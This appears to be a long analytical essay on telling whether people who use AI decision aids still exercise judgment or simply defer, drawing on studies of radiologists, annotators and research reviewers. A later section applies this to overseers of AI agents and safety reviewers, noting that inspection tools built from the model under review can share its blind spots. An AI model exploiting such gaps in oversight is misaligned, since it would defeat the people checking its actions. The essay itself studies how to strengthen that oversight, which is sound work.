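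Seeing the AI's findings from the start made the radiologists agree more with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.55, compared with 0.49 for those who answered before seeing the findings. But they were not clearly more accurate (91% versus 90%).

The follow-rate gap helps to explain why. For findings on which experts should mostly agree, the radiologists who saw the AI's view immediately followed it 96% of the time when it was right and 38% when it was wrong. Those who answered first followed it 94% and 34% of the time. The gaps are 58 and 60 points, too close to tell apart in such a small study. Answering first made the radiologists a little less willing to follow the AI, but not noticeably better at judging when they should.

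Asking officers for a first judgment in every case therefore changes how the office being measured makes decisions. The agency may prefer this change, particularly if its aid is often wrong. If it only wants to measure, it should ask in a random sample of cases and compare the final decisions in those cases with the rest. It could also have separate officers judge some of the files without the aid. That avoids committing the deciding officers to a first judgment, but it can't show whether any particular officer changed her mind.

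An officer who knows that a recommendation is coming may also enter a quick guess as her first judgment, and her later switch to the aid's answer would then look more deferential than it was. The agency can check for this by comparing the accuracy of first judgments with the accuracy of judgments by officers who never see the aid.

### Time and clicks

Managers could instead check how long officers spend on each case and which documents they open, but these records are weak evidence of deference. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image on average, although one group was more influenced by the AI. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six. The researchers also discarded the 3% of cases that took longer than 15 minutes, assuming that people had taken a break.

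Decision time is weak evidence of whether an officer deferred to the recommendation. She may decide quickly because the case is easy or she is experienced, or slowly because she read the whole file, even if she would have accepted the recommendation whatever was in the file. Click logs have the same weakness, since opening a document doesn't prove that its contents could have changed the result.

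An agency can still use time and click logs to identify some cases that an officer did not properly review. An officer who approves a recommendation 20 seconds after opening a 50-page file has not read it, and one who never opens the doctor's letter can't have weighed it. These logs can help the agency decide where to seed errors, but keeping a file open for a long time should not count as proof of judgment.

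### Measures that share a name

Researchers measure reliance on AI in ways that can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Rates of agreement and switching do not show whether people were right to rely on the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also distinguishes how far people rely on advice from how far they should.

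The word "over-reliance" has more than one meaning. The oldest definition in the review covers anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer. A newer one covers only people who first had the right answer and gave it up. Someone whose own mistake matches the AI's therefore counts under the first definition but not the second. A third approach uses "beneficial over-reliance" for correcting a mistake by following good advice, which most people would call good judgment.

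*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures from the newer approach, both of which exclude cases where a person agreed with the AI from the start. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when the AI is right and they were wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two into a ratio by dividing the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice.

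The table applies these measures to the two offices, assuming that each officer recorded a first answer and that doing so did not affect her final one.

| Measure | Checking office | Deferring office |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agree with the aid | 95% | 100% |
| Switches to the aid's answer after initial disagreement | 81% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 63% | 0% |
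| Ratio of following correct to following wrong advice | 2.7 | 1 |
| Over-reliance, as the share of wrong advice that officers end up following | 50% | 100% |
| Over-reliance, as right answers given up per initial disagreement | 12% | 31% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 95% | 90% |

The first two measures rank the deferring office higher if more reliance counts as better, and the third doesn't distinguish the offices. Both versions of over-reliance rank the offices correctly but give very different impressions of how much officers over-rely. The second version, which follows the formula in the review's appendix, gives an over-reliance rate of only 31% for officers who accept every recommendation.

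The ratio has a different flaw. Someone who follows 2% of correct advice and 1% of wrong advice gets the same score as someone who follows 80% and 40%, although the first person hardly uses the aid. The follow-rate gap distinguishes them, since it is 1 percentage point for the first person and 40 for the second.

Accuracy is the simplest measure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) defines reliance as appropriate when the final decision is correct. By that definition, 90% of the deferring office's decisions show appropriate reliance, even though nobody there checks anything. The study also counts how often people rightly or wrongly followed the AI, and how often they rightly or wrongly overrode it. These four counts are much more useful than accuracy alone, because an agency can use them to calculate both the override rate and the follow-rate gap.

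These experiments also differ from an agency's work. Twenty of the 22 used lay people, mostly hired online, and 20 asked for a judgment before showing the AI's advice. If people become attached to their first answers, as the radiologists did, most of this research understates how readily they would follow an aid that gives its advice before they make a judgment.

### Combining the results

An agency should first give the same files to several officers, with and without the aid, to see whether disagreement has fallen, which grant rates can't show. The agency can then use seeded errors to estimate each officer's follow-rate gap, and ordinary claims to check whether outside facts still affect decisions. No single result can distinguish greater consistency from deference, but some combinations can do so with little doubt.

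| Disagreement on the same files | Follow-rate gap, from seeded errors | Effect of outside facts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Well above zero for most officers | Survives | A consistency gain |
| Falls | Near zero, with almost no overrides | Disappears | Abdication, or a deliberate policy of deference. Either way, the agency needs another check on the aid. |
| Falls | Near zero, with regular overrides | Disappears | Officers reject advice more or less at random, perhaps to meet a target. |
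| Falls | Near zero | Survives | Officers add facts that the aid lacks, but accept whatever it does with the facts it has. |
| Falls | Well above zero | Disappears | Officers check the aid's work but no longer look beyond it, or the aid now supplies the same information. |
| Falls somewhat | High for some officers and near zero for others | Survives for some officers only | Some officers defer and others ignore the aid. |
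| Hardly changes | Well above zero | Survives | Officers still judge cases, but the aid has little influence on them. |

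## What if there is no agreed right answer?

The follow-rate gap and most other measures of reliance depend on a reference standard, the set of answers researchers treat as correct when they score decisions. If experts dispute those answers, the same behaviour can look like good judgment by one standard and over-reliance by another.

### Fifty knee X-rays, scored twice

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same set of decisions against two reference standards. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students with no medical training looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI classifier and once without it. The two sessions were four weeks apart, in random order. In the AI session, each student gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's, and could then change their answer. The researchers had deliberately chosen images on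 which the AI made many mistakes, so it matched the public labels on only 35 of the 50.

Those labels came with the public collection that supplied the X-rays. They use a scale from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe), on which 1 means doubtful. Half of the chosen images were labeled 0 and the other half 2 or more. The students' answers agreed with these labels 60.4% of the time without the AI and 65.3% with it, a gain that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.002).

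A radiologist and two trainees also graded the images, without seeing the public labels or the AI's answers, and then discussed their disagreements. They judged 23 of the 50 images doubtful. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that could be luck (p = 0.178). A more sensitive test compared each student's answers just before and after seeing the AI's, and it showed a small benefit on these 27 images. Students changed 61 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong (p = 0.046).

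Most of the original gain came from the images the panel couldn't classify. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy, as measured against the public labels, by 7.7 percentage points on those 23 images and by 2.5 points on the rest. The AI matched the public label on 15 of the 23, so following it usually counted as correct, even though the panel thought neither answer was clearly right.

The study's published figures also give the students' follow-rate gap under each standard:

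| | Public labels, 50 images | Panel's answers, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Students agreed with the AI when it was right | 73% | 85% |
| Students agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 52% | 35% |
| Follow-rate gap | 21 points | 50 points |

The students accepted about half of the AI's mistakes as measured by the public labels, but about a third as measured by the panel's answers. Roughly two thirds of the change in the gap comes from leaving out the doubtful images, and the rest comes from five images that were labeled healthy in the public data but that the panel judged diseased. Extraverts also looked less accurate than other students by the public labels, but not by the panel's answers.

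The panel's answers may be no closer to the truth than the public labels. Before their discussion, the three readers' agreement was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They sometimes settled on different grades for images that had received the same three initial grades. Their grades were also more severe on average than the public labels. The study was small, and a quarter of the enrolled students missed the second session. It shows that conclusions about reliance can depend on the reference standard, but not which of these two standards is better.

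### When the answer key repeats the aid's mistakes

A reference standard is especially risky if the aid learned from the same source, as the knee classifier did. Two of the X-rays were healthy according to both the public labels and the AI, but the panel found osteoarthritis in them. Students agreed with the AI in 51 of their 102 readings of these images, and all 51 counted as correct under the public labels.

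Baltay and colleagues did not find that the AI generally shared the labels' errors. It matched the public label on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with that label, compared with 82% of the others. On three images, students who agreed with the AI and the panel instead lost points because of the labels.

The problem could be much worse in an agency that trains its aid on past decisions and then scores its officers against past decisions. Suppose the aid errs on 10 of 100 cases, and the answer key contains eight of the same errors. An officer who accepts everything the aid suggests makes 10 mistakes but is marked wrong on only two. An officer who catches half of the aid's errors makes five mistakes and is also marked wrong on five cases, four where she corrected a shared error and one where she missed an error that the key doesn't share. The deferring officer therefore gets the better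 score despite making twice as many mistakes.

The follow-rate gap would still identify the deferring officer, because her gap is zero whatever answers the key contains. But by this key the aid is wrong in only two of 100 cases, so the agency would need many more cases to estimate anyone's gap. If the key repeated all ten errors, the agency could not calculate a gap. Seeded errors avoid this problem if the agency plants them only in cases where independent experts agree on the answer.

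### Does it matter who decides a borderline case?

Indeterminate cases have no single right answer. In *Luck in the Courts* (2008), the legal scholar Menachem Mautner argues that consistency matters even in these cases. Suppose 60% of a court's judges would acquit a defendant, John, and 40% would convict him. If the court assigns one judge at random, John has a 40% chance of conviction, although he would go free if all the judges voted. With three judges, his chance of acquittal rises to about 65%, and with five to about 68%.

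Mautner concludes that each decision should be as close as possible to the one most of the system's judges would have reached. He claims only that John's freedom should depend less on which judges hear his case, not that the majority is always right. He recommends larger panels for serious cases and accepts that other considerations may sometimes outweigh reducing luck.

He also wants the judges on a panel to decide without knowing one another's views. He cites a rule, recorded by the medieval jurist Maimonides, that the most prominent judge must not speak first in a capital case, because the others might defer to him. An office where everyone sees the aid's recommendation before deciding breaks this rule in every case.

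Mautner's standard can distinguish between two aids that produce the same agreement. Suppose 60% of an agency's officers, working unaided, would grant one kind of borderline claim. If one aid recommends granting all such claims and every officer complies, every claimant gets the result most officers favour. If a second aid recommends refusing them all and every officer complies, no claimant gets that result. Both aids reduce the chance that two randomly chosen officers disagree from 48% to zero, but by Mautner's standard the second is worse than no aid.

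Even an aid that recommends what most officers would decide can change policy. If 40% of officers would grant a given type of claim, unaided officers grant 40 in every 100, but officers who follow the aid grant none.

A uniform answer can also make many outcomes depend on the luck of a single decision. Mautner describes a case in which the American judge Richard Posner refused to let thousands of people sue a maker of contaminated blood products in a single class action. Twelve of the thirteen courts that had heard such claims had rejected them, yet losing the class action before a single jury would have bankrupted the company. An aid that settles every borderline claim creates a similar risk, because any leaning it has affects all the claims, whereas officers' personal leanings partly cancel out over thousands of them.

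The legal scholar Christopher Peters, in *Foolish Consistency* (1996), argues that a past result is not in itself a reason to repeat it. Suppose a clerical error allows someone who failed the bar exam to practise law. By Peters's reasoning, the next candidate with the same score has no right to be admitted. Admitting her would be a second wrong decision, and would treat her differently from everyone whose exam the authorities handled correctly. It would also make her result depend on who came before her, which has nothing to do with her fitness to practise.

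Peters does think consistency has practical value. It helps people plan, protects those who relied on earlier decisions, saves courts time and maintains public confidence. A court should weigh these benefits against everything else that matters in the case, and sometimes they will justify following a bad precedent.

His argument assumes that each case has a just result, so it doesn't directly cover indeterminate cases. Where either result is acceptable, repeating the earlier one does no injustice, and a modest practical benefit may be enough to justify it. But the agency would have to show this benefit. Uniform decisions don't help claimants plan if nobody tells them how the aid treats borderline claims, or if its answers change every time the developer retrains it.

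Peters also holds that chance is generally irrelevant to how people deserve to be treated, which is a reason not to let a claim's outcome depend on which officer gets it, even if consistency has no value of its own. Both arguments can therefore support a common rule for borderline claims, but neither supports adopting whatever rule the aid happens to contain.

### Who chooses the uniform answer?

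When officers decide borderline claims separately, they share the choice. When they all follow an aid, the choice passes to the people who selected its training data and set its cut-offs, who may not realise they are making it. The knee classifier's developers left images labelled doubtful out of its training because that grade fits neither "healthy" nor "diseased". The software still had to call every X-ray one or the other, and it called nine of the panel's 23 doubtful images diseased and 14 healthy, although nobody had decided how it should treat them.

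An agency that wants uniform answers should make this choice openly. For example, it could publish a rule that evenly balanced medical evidence counts in the claimant's favour. Claimants could then challenge the rule in court, and legislators could change it. Neither is easy when the rule exists only as a pattern in a model's output.

### Comparing officers with unaided colleagues

To apply Mautner's standard, an agency has to find out what its officers would decide without the aid. It can draw a random sample of files and ask several officers to judge each one separately, without seeing the aid's recommendation. It can then compare their decisions with those of officers who used the aid on the same files.

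The table returns to the claims that 60% of unaided officers would grant.

| | Two officers with the aid agree | An officer with the aid agrees with one without it |
|---|---|---|
| The aid has no influence | 52% | 52% |
| Everyone follows a recommendation to grant | 100% | 60% |
| Everyone follows a recommendation to refuse | 100% | 40% |

Officers with the aid agree completely whichever answer it recommends. The agency can tell whether they agree on the majority's answer only by comparing them with unaided colleagues. That comparison doesn't show whether the officers still judge the claims themselves, so the agency also needs to test them with deliberately wrong recommendations in clear cases.

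The panel must be large enough to distinguish clear cases from borderline ones. If officers as a whole are evenly split on a claim, a panel of three will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, while a panel of seven will be unanimous less than 2% of the time.

An unaided panel can still share a bias. Officers who have used the aid for years may also have lost some skill or picked up its patterns of judgment, so the best time to collect the panel's judgments is before the agency introduces the aid. Afterwards, the agency could keep a small group of officers who work without it.

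### Reporting borderline cases separately

The agency can treat the panel's answer as correct when the panel is nearly unanimous, and use it to calculate error rates and follow-rate gaps. When the panel splits, the agency can still report how often officers agree, whether the aid has made them more or less generous, and how strongly its recommendations influence them.

The agency can measure the aid's influence on officers without knowing the right answer. In a trial on past files, it could show some officers a recommendation to grant a claim and others a recommendation to refuse it. If 85% of the first group grant the claim and 40% of the second do, the recommendation has shifted the grant rate by 45 percentage points. The shift would be 100 points if everyone deferred to the aid and zero if everyone ignored it. A large shift on a borderline claim shows that the aid's designers largely determine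 the result, though it isn't evidence of error.

Researchers should also say how they handled doubtful cases, because this can determine what they find. When Baltay and colleagues left out the 23 doubtful images, every AI error that the students accepted was a missed case of disease. When they counted those images as healthy, 247 of the 354 accepted errors were false alarms, even though the students' answers had not changed.

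People who have not seen the aid's output should decide which cases are borderline. Otherwise, an agency could hide the aid's worst failures by calling them matters of opinion. Disagreement doesn't prove that a case is indeterminate. Radiologists disagree about mammograms even though each woman either has cancer or does not. The share of files that split a panel is therefore only a rough guide to the share of indeterminate cases, but it is a better starting point than a guess for Fischman's indeterminacy-error curve.

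### Aids that give no answer

An aid can also help people notice their own inconsistencies without recommending a result. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 people to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates in one of five ways. Some reviewed the apartments one by one, with or without a computer's price estimate. The others reviewed 15 pairs of apartments.

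The researchers picked the pairs at random for some of these people. For the rest, software picked pairs that the person had ranked differently from most people, such as a small apartment priced above a large one. Half of this group also saw which apartment the software expected to cost more.

The table shows how much closer people's estimates moved to the true price (accuracy) and to the average estimate (consistency).

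| How people reviewed their estimates | Estimates changed | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, no help | 29% | Not significant | Not significant |
| One by one, with the computer's price | 67% | $104,863 | $122,188 |
| Random pairs | 29% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Chosen pairs | 39% | $33,132 | $26,486 |
| Chosen pairs, with the expected order | 43% | $28,054 | $26,314 |

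Showing people a price made them far more consistent than showing them chosen pairs. But as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out, people who move towards the same advice will trivially become more consistent. Those who saw only the chosen pairs had no figure to copy, so they had to work out any new price themselves. They also did about as well on another measure, disagreement with the majority about which of two apartments cost more, which each of the three successful methods reduced by around 7 percentage points.

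People probably changed some estimates simply because someone asked them to look again. They changed 44% of the estimates they saw even when the pairs were random. But they changed 69% when the pairs were chosen, and only the chosen pairs made their estimates more accurate and consistent.

The software did not need true prices to pick the pairs. It learned from 800 other people who had compared apartments without help, so an agency could use the same method where it has no reference standard. However, the method pushes people towards the majority, because it flags only rankings that most people would reject. Revealing the expected order made no significant difference, perhaps because people could already guess it.

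Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that such methods can silence minority views. If only one officer recognised a certain kind of forged letter, she would have to defend her decisions repeatedly.

The experiment tested members of the public in a single session, on a task with true answers, so professionals deciding borderline claims may respond differently. People also took longer to review the chosen pairs than to make their original estimates.

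A benefits office could adapt the idea by showing an officer two of her own draft decisions that reach different results on similar facts. She would then have to explain the difference or change one of the decisions. Because the software would compare her decisions only with each other, it would not push her towards the majority. It might make her more consistent from day to day, but a strict officer could remain strict in every case.

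## How can the people who oversee AI systems be tested?

Some deciders judge the work of AI systems rather than cases about people. Raters choose the better of two chatbot answers, and developers train models on their choices. Annotators label text or images, and researchers use the labels to train or score models. Safety reviewers read evidence about whether a model is fit for release. Others approve or reject actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, before an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself) takes them. For any of these people, an AI aid may suggest a label, summarise the evidence or recommend approval.

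The tests for benefits officers also work here, with two complications. People who collect labels treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels, so an aid that everyone copies makes bad labels look reliable. The aid is also often a language model similar to the one under review, so it may miss the same faults.

### Labels that move towards the model

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how a model's suggestions change people's labels. They hired 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the main task, five people read each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked without suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggested themes, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form.

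The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the labels in advance produced the 38%. Annotators who saw suggestions were still reading, since they spent at least as long on each excerpt as those without them and failed simple comprehension checks no more often. But the checks used excerpts on which nearly everyone agrees, so they don't show whether people would have rejected a bad suggestion.

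Some of the new agreement may have come from greater consistency. Someone choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind her of it. The experiment can't separate such reminders from copying, because the task had no agreed right answers and the researchers planted no wrong suggestions. Suggesting some themes that clearly don't fit an excerpt could show how much of the agreement came from copying.

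The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. Without suggestions, there were only 4 excerpts out of 200 in which a majority of annotators found that the speaker based vaccination decisions on data. With text suggestions, there were 19, and data went from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to one of the more common ones.

The models also appeared to improve, although their answers had not changed. Schroeder and colleagues scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the labels in the answer key and adds few others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, which made suggestions to a separate group, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on the same comparison.

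The annotators were not experts, and experts might resist more of the suggestions. Newer models would probably suggest better labels, but measuring the improvement would still require labels from people who had not seen the suggestions.

### An aid with the same blind spot

Researchers could score one model against labels that people made with another model's suggestions, but this gives limited protection against inflated scores. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.62, which was closer than either model came to the unaided annotators. An answer key that people made with Llama's help would therefore probably inflate GPT-4's score too, although Schroeder and colleagues did not test this.

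This problem is more serious for safety reviewers when their inspection tools come from the model they are inspecting. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two versions of the OLMo-2 model, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other model's. The researchers found the same pattern in 20 models with secret words.

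If everyone on a safety team used the food-fixated oracle to inspect the food-fixated model, they might all agree that nothing was wrong. A colleague using the other oracle would correctly disagree, but a laboratory that gave the whole team one tool for consistency would lose that warning. Planted faults would not reveal the weakness if the laboratory planted only faults that the tool lacks, so it should also test the tool on a fault that the tool shares with the model under review.

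### Judging safety research

People who judge proposals for AI safety research rarely have a right answer to check their judgments against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models predict the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and could revise their scores.

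The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. The label for each pair is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers outside the discussion matched these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. The other 18 models, including the newer Claude Opus 5 at 51%, scored within the range that guessing could produce.

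Suppose two reviewers each match the label 77% of the time and their errors are independent. Both match it on 59% of pairs and both miss it on 5%, so they agree on about 65% after rounding. When they agree, they match the label 92% of the time. If both start following the best model, a manager would see agreement rise from 65% to 100%, but a unanimous verdict would be much weaker evidence because it would match the label only 60% of the time. Adding ten more reviewers who followed the same model would not help, because the effective number of reviewers would still be one.

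An aid that approves almost everything has a similar effect. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, as judged by experts. An older model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it recognised to 55.6% but lowered the share of sound ones to 74.4%. If half the proposals were unsound, reviewers who always followed this model would approve 97% of them with the first prompt and 59% with the second. In both cases the reviewers would agree perfectly with each other, but whoever wrote the prompt would have decided how strict they were.

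The 77% in *TASTE* should be read with some caution. The labels are opinions, and nobody carried out the projects to see which would succeed. Baig and colleagues also chose pairs on which one researcher had a strong preference, so agreement on ordinary pairs would be lower. Researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal, plus four for discussion. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The model's 60% is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, because it is based on 92 pairs.

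### Better agreement without a recommendation

In the study by Baig and colleagues, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of their peers only 53% of the time before any discussion, which is close to chance. The study had them discuss their judgments in pairs, where a laboratory might instead have given them all an AI recommendation. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so the discussion seems to have added something beyond a compromise.

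Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. Perhaps discussion helped researchers recognise which of their judgments were sound more than it improved their judgments overall. The rise to 68% could also be luck, because it is based on about 60 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues' way of measuring agreement is still useful. They compared each researcher with people outside the conversation, so partners who talked each other into the same mistake got no credit for agreeing. A laboratory can test an AI aid the same way, by comparing reviewers who used it with reviewers who did not.

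Baig and colleagues also used a model to sort 129 disagreements by cause. In about a third, a researcher had misread the proposal, both had found the text confusing, or one did not know about earlier work. An aid could fix many of these by pointing to the relevant passage or paper, without recommending a verdict. In another 44%, the researchers made different predictions about how AI would behave or gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. If an aid recommended an answer in those cases, it would settle the verdict but leave the difference of opinion unresolved.

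Consulting several models would not necessarily give a reviewer independent opinions. Many models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models in comparing proposals written for the same question rose by an average of 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, but reviewers who had consulted different models on them might well have made the same mistakes.

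### Why one experiment can mislead

People may check a new aid carefully and an old one hardly at all, or they may learn its weaknesses and use it better. So a week-long laboratory test in which reviewers catch an aid's errors is not enough to conclude that the aid is safe to use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in how people use an aid over time.

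Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects of an aid. The invented figures below illustrate these effects for four groups of reviewers who look for faults in the same month.

| Reviewers' experience with the aid | Faults they catch this month |
|---|---|
| Have never had it | 60% |
| Have it for the first time this month | 75% |
| Have had it for six months and still do | 68% |
| Had it until this month and now work without it | 50% |

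The immediate effect is the gain when someone first gets the aid, here 15 percentage points (75 minus 60). The habituation effect is the change due to repeated use, here a loss of 7 points (68 minus 75). They add up to the global effect of 8 points, which compares people who always have the aid with people who never do. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it. Here it is a loss of 10 points (50 minus 60), which would mean reviewers had lost some of their own skill.

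A laboratory that looked only at its experienced users would compare the last two rows and conclude that the aid adds 18 points, but 10 of those points exist only because the reviewers have become worse at working without it. The more an aid weakens people's skills, the more valuable it appears in this comparison.

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning reviewers to different schedules. Some always have the aid, some never do, and the rest either gain it or lose it partway through, at different times. A trial with five periods has ten schedules and so needs at least ten reviewers. Spreading people across so many schedules makes the estimate of the global effect less precise, and a small team may have to use fewer schedules.

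A negative habituation effect may mean that reviewers have begun to accept everything, or that they have grown tired of the aid and begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which. The two components of the follow-rate gap would also help, because growing deference raises the share of wrong advice that people follow, while growing disregard lowers the share of right advice they follow.

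### How the test changes the reviewer

In many trials, each person sees the aid's recommendations in a random half of their cases. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that this design can change how people respond. Someone who sees recommendations in every case may build her routine around them, while someone who sees them only occasionally may keep using her usual method.

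A trial that gives a reviewer advice in only some of her cases can understate how much she will defer after a full rollout. Suppose the rate at which she follows advice she disagrees with is 30%, plus 40 percentage points multiplied by the share of her cases that come with advice. She follows such advice 50% of the time in a trial that gives her advice in half her cases, and 70% of the time once every case comes with it. If she and the aid would disagree on a fifth of cases, the advice changes 10% of her aided decisions in the trial and 14% after the rollout.

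Raji and Liu also model people who become less responsive when an aid raises too many alarms, and people who trust it less after seeing it make mistakes. In the first model, a trial that aids half of each person's cases overstates the effect of a full rollout, because people will ignore a larger share of the alarms once they see twice as many.

Raji and Liu illustrated these effects with data from the Dane County bail trial, in which one judge saw a risk score in every second case. They simulated several judges and found that allocating the scores differently could change the estimated effect by up to ten times for some groups of defendants, but hardly at all for others. These results depend on how they assumed the judges would behave, and don't show that the real judge reacted this way. The trial's researchers had tested for carry-over between cases and found none. Raji and Liu reply that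 the test only shuffled the order of the cases, so it could not detect a habit caused by the overall share of cases with a score.

### Does unaided skill decline?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI aid. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and in 22.4% in the three months after. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions this as a fall of about 6%, but it is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the earlier detection rate.

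The fall was larger than chance would easily explain, but the aid may not have caused all of it. The study compared different patients at different times, so a change in workload or in who came for an examination could also have lowered the rate. Measuring the aid's effect on skill would require a comparison with doctors who had never used AI, over the same months, and the study had no such group. Wang and Baiocchi, who cite the study, describe the evidence on loss of skill as only beginning to emerge and say that researchers have not yet settled how to measure that loss.

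Overseers of AI systems are especially hard to test because the work they review changes quickly. If annotators catch fewer errors this year than last, they may have lost skill, or the model's remaining errors may have become harder to see. A laboratory can separate these explanations by setting aside some old cases and later giving them to both experienced users of the aid and people who have never used it.

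### A monitoring plan

Suppose 20 people approve an AI agent's actions, and their employer plans to give them an aid that summarises each action and recommends a decision. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.99% of the time and always agrees with a colleague who does the same. The employer therefore couldn't tell from accuracy or agreement on ordinary work whether anyone is checking the actions.

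Before introducing the aid, the employer should ask all 20 overseers to judge alone the same set of past actions, including some with known faults. This shows how often they disagree, how many faults they catch and how many harmless actions they reject. The last figure matters because someone who rejects everything catches every fault. The employer should save some cases for later.

The employer can then introduce the aid to randomly chosen groups at different times, and later withdraw it from some of them for a while. If each group's decisions change when that group receives the aid, rather than every group's changing at the same time, the aid is a more likely cause than a new policy or a harder batch of work. The test of screeners in Allegheny County showed that a small team can reveal little about disagreement, so the employer should give many of the same cases to several reviewers instead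 of comparing their approval rates.

Even after the rollout, reviewers should receive a random tenth of actions without the aid's summary or recommendation, and they should not be able to choose which ones. These cases keep people in practice and show whether their unaided skill is declining. A small share also distorts their habits less than an even split would. In the example based on Raji and Liu's model, a reviewer who gets advice in 90% of cases follows it 66% of the time when she disagrees, close to the 70% when she gets advice in every case. In annotation, the unaided share also provides labels for scoring models, because researchers should score models only against labels from people who did not see a model's suggestions.

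The employer also needs to test overseers with planted errors. It can plant a harmful action in a copy of the computer system, where the action affects nobody, and have the aid recommend approval. For annotation, it can plant wrong labels and remove them before anyone trains a model on them. It can give safety reviewers an old report with an added flaw, as long as no release depends on their verdict. The planted errors should include omissions and faults that the aid is known to miss.

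Planting errors also changes people's behaviour. Reviewers who find a fault in one action out of 100 will probably look harder than reviewers who find one in 10,000. They may also trust the aid less, as in Raji and Liu's model. If the employer tested reviewers for a month and then stopped, it would probably overestimate how many faults they catch afterwards. It could instead keep planting errors, as many airports do with images of weapons, so that the extra alertness lasts. The employer could measure how strongly the test affects reviewers by giving different groups different numbers of planted errors.

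Finally, the employer should repeat the measurements every few months, and whenever a developer updates the aid or the agent. Wang and Baiocchi's design assumes that the aid stays the same during a trial, but language models often change. If each of the 20 reviewers sees ten different planted errors per quarter and the team catches half of the 200, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large decline in the team's catch rate, but ten cases are too few to judge one reviewer. The employer should decide beforehand what it will do if the catch rate falls below the unaided baseline, such as removing the recommendation but keeping the summary, then testing again.

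### What the law asks for

The law requires much less than this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or deciding benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

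These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to test them on known errors. Developers must document which oversight measures a system needs, but they could describe a clear screen and a working stop button without measuring whether people notice mistakes. A regulator might still ask for evidence that people notice them, since the article requires oversight to be effective.

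For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second person adds little if both begin with the system's answer and tend to accept it.

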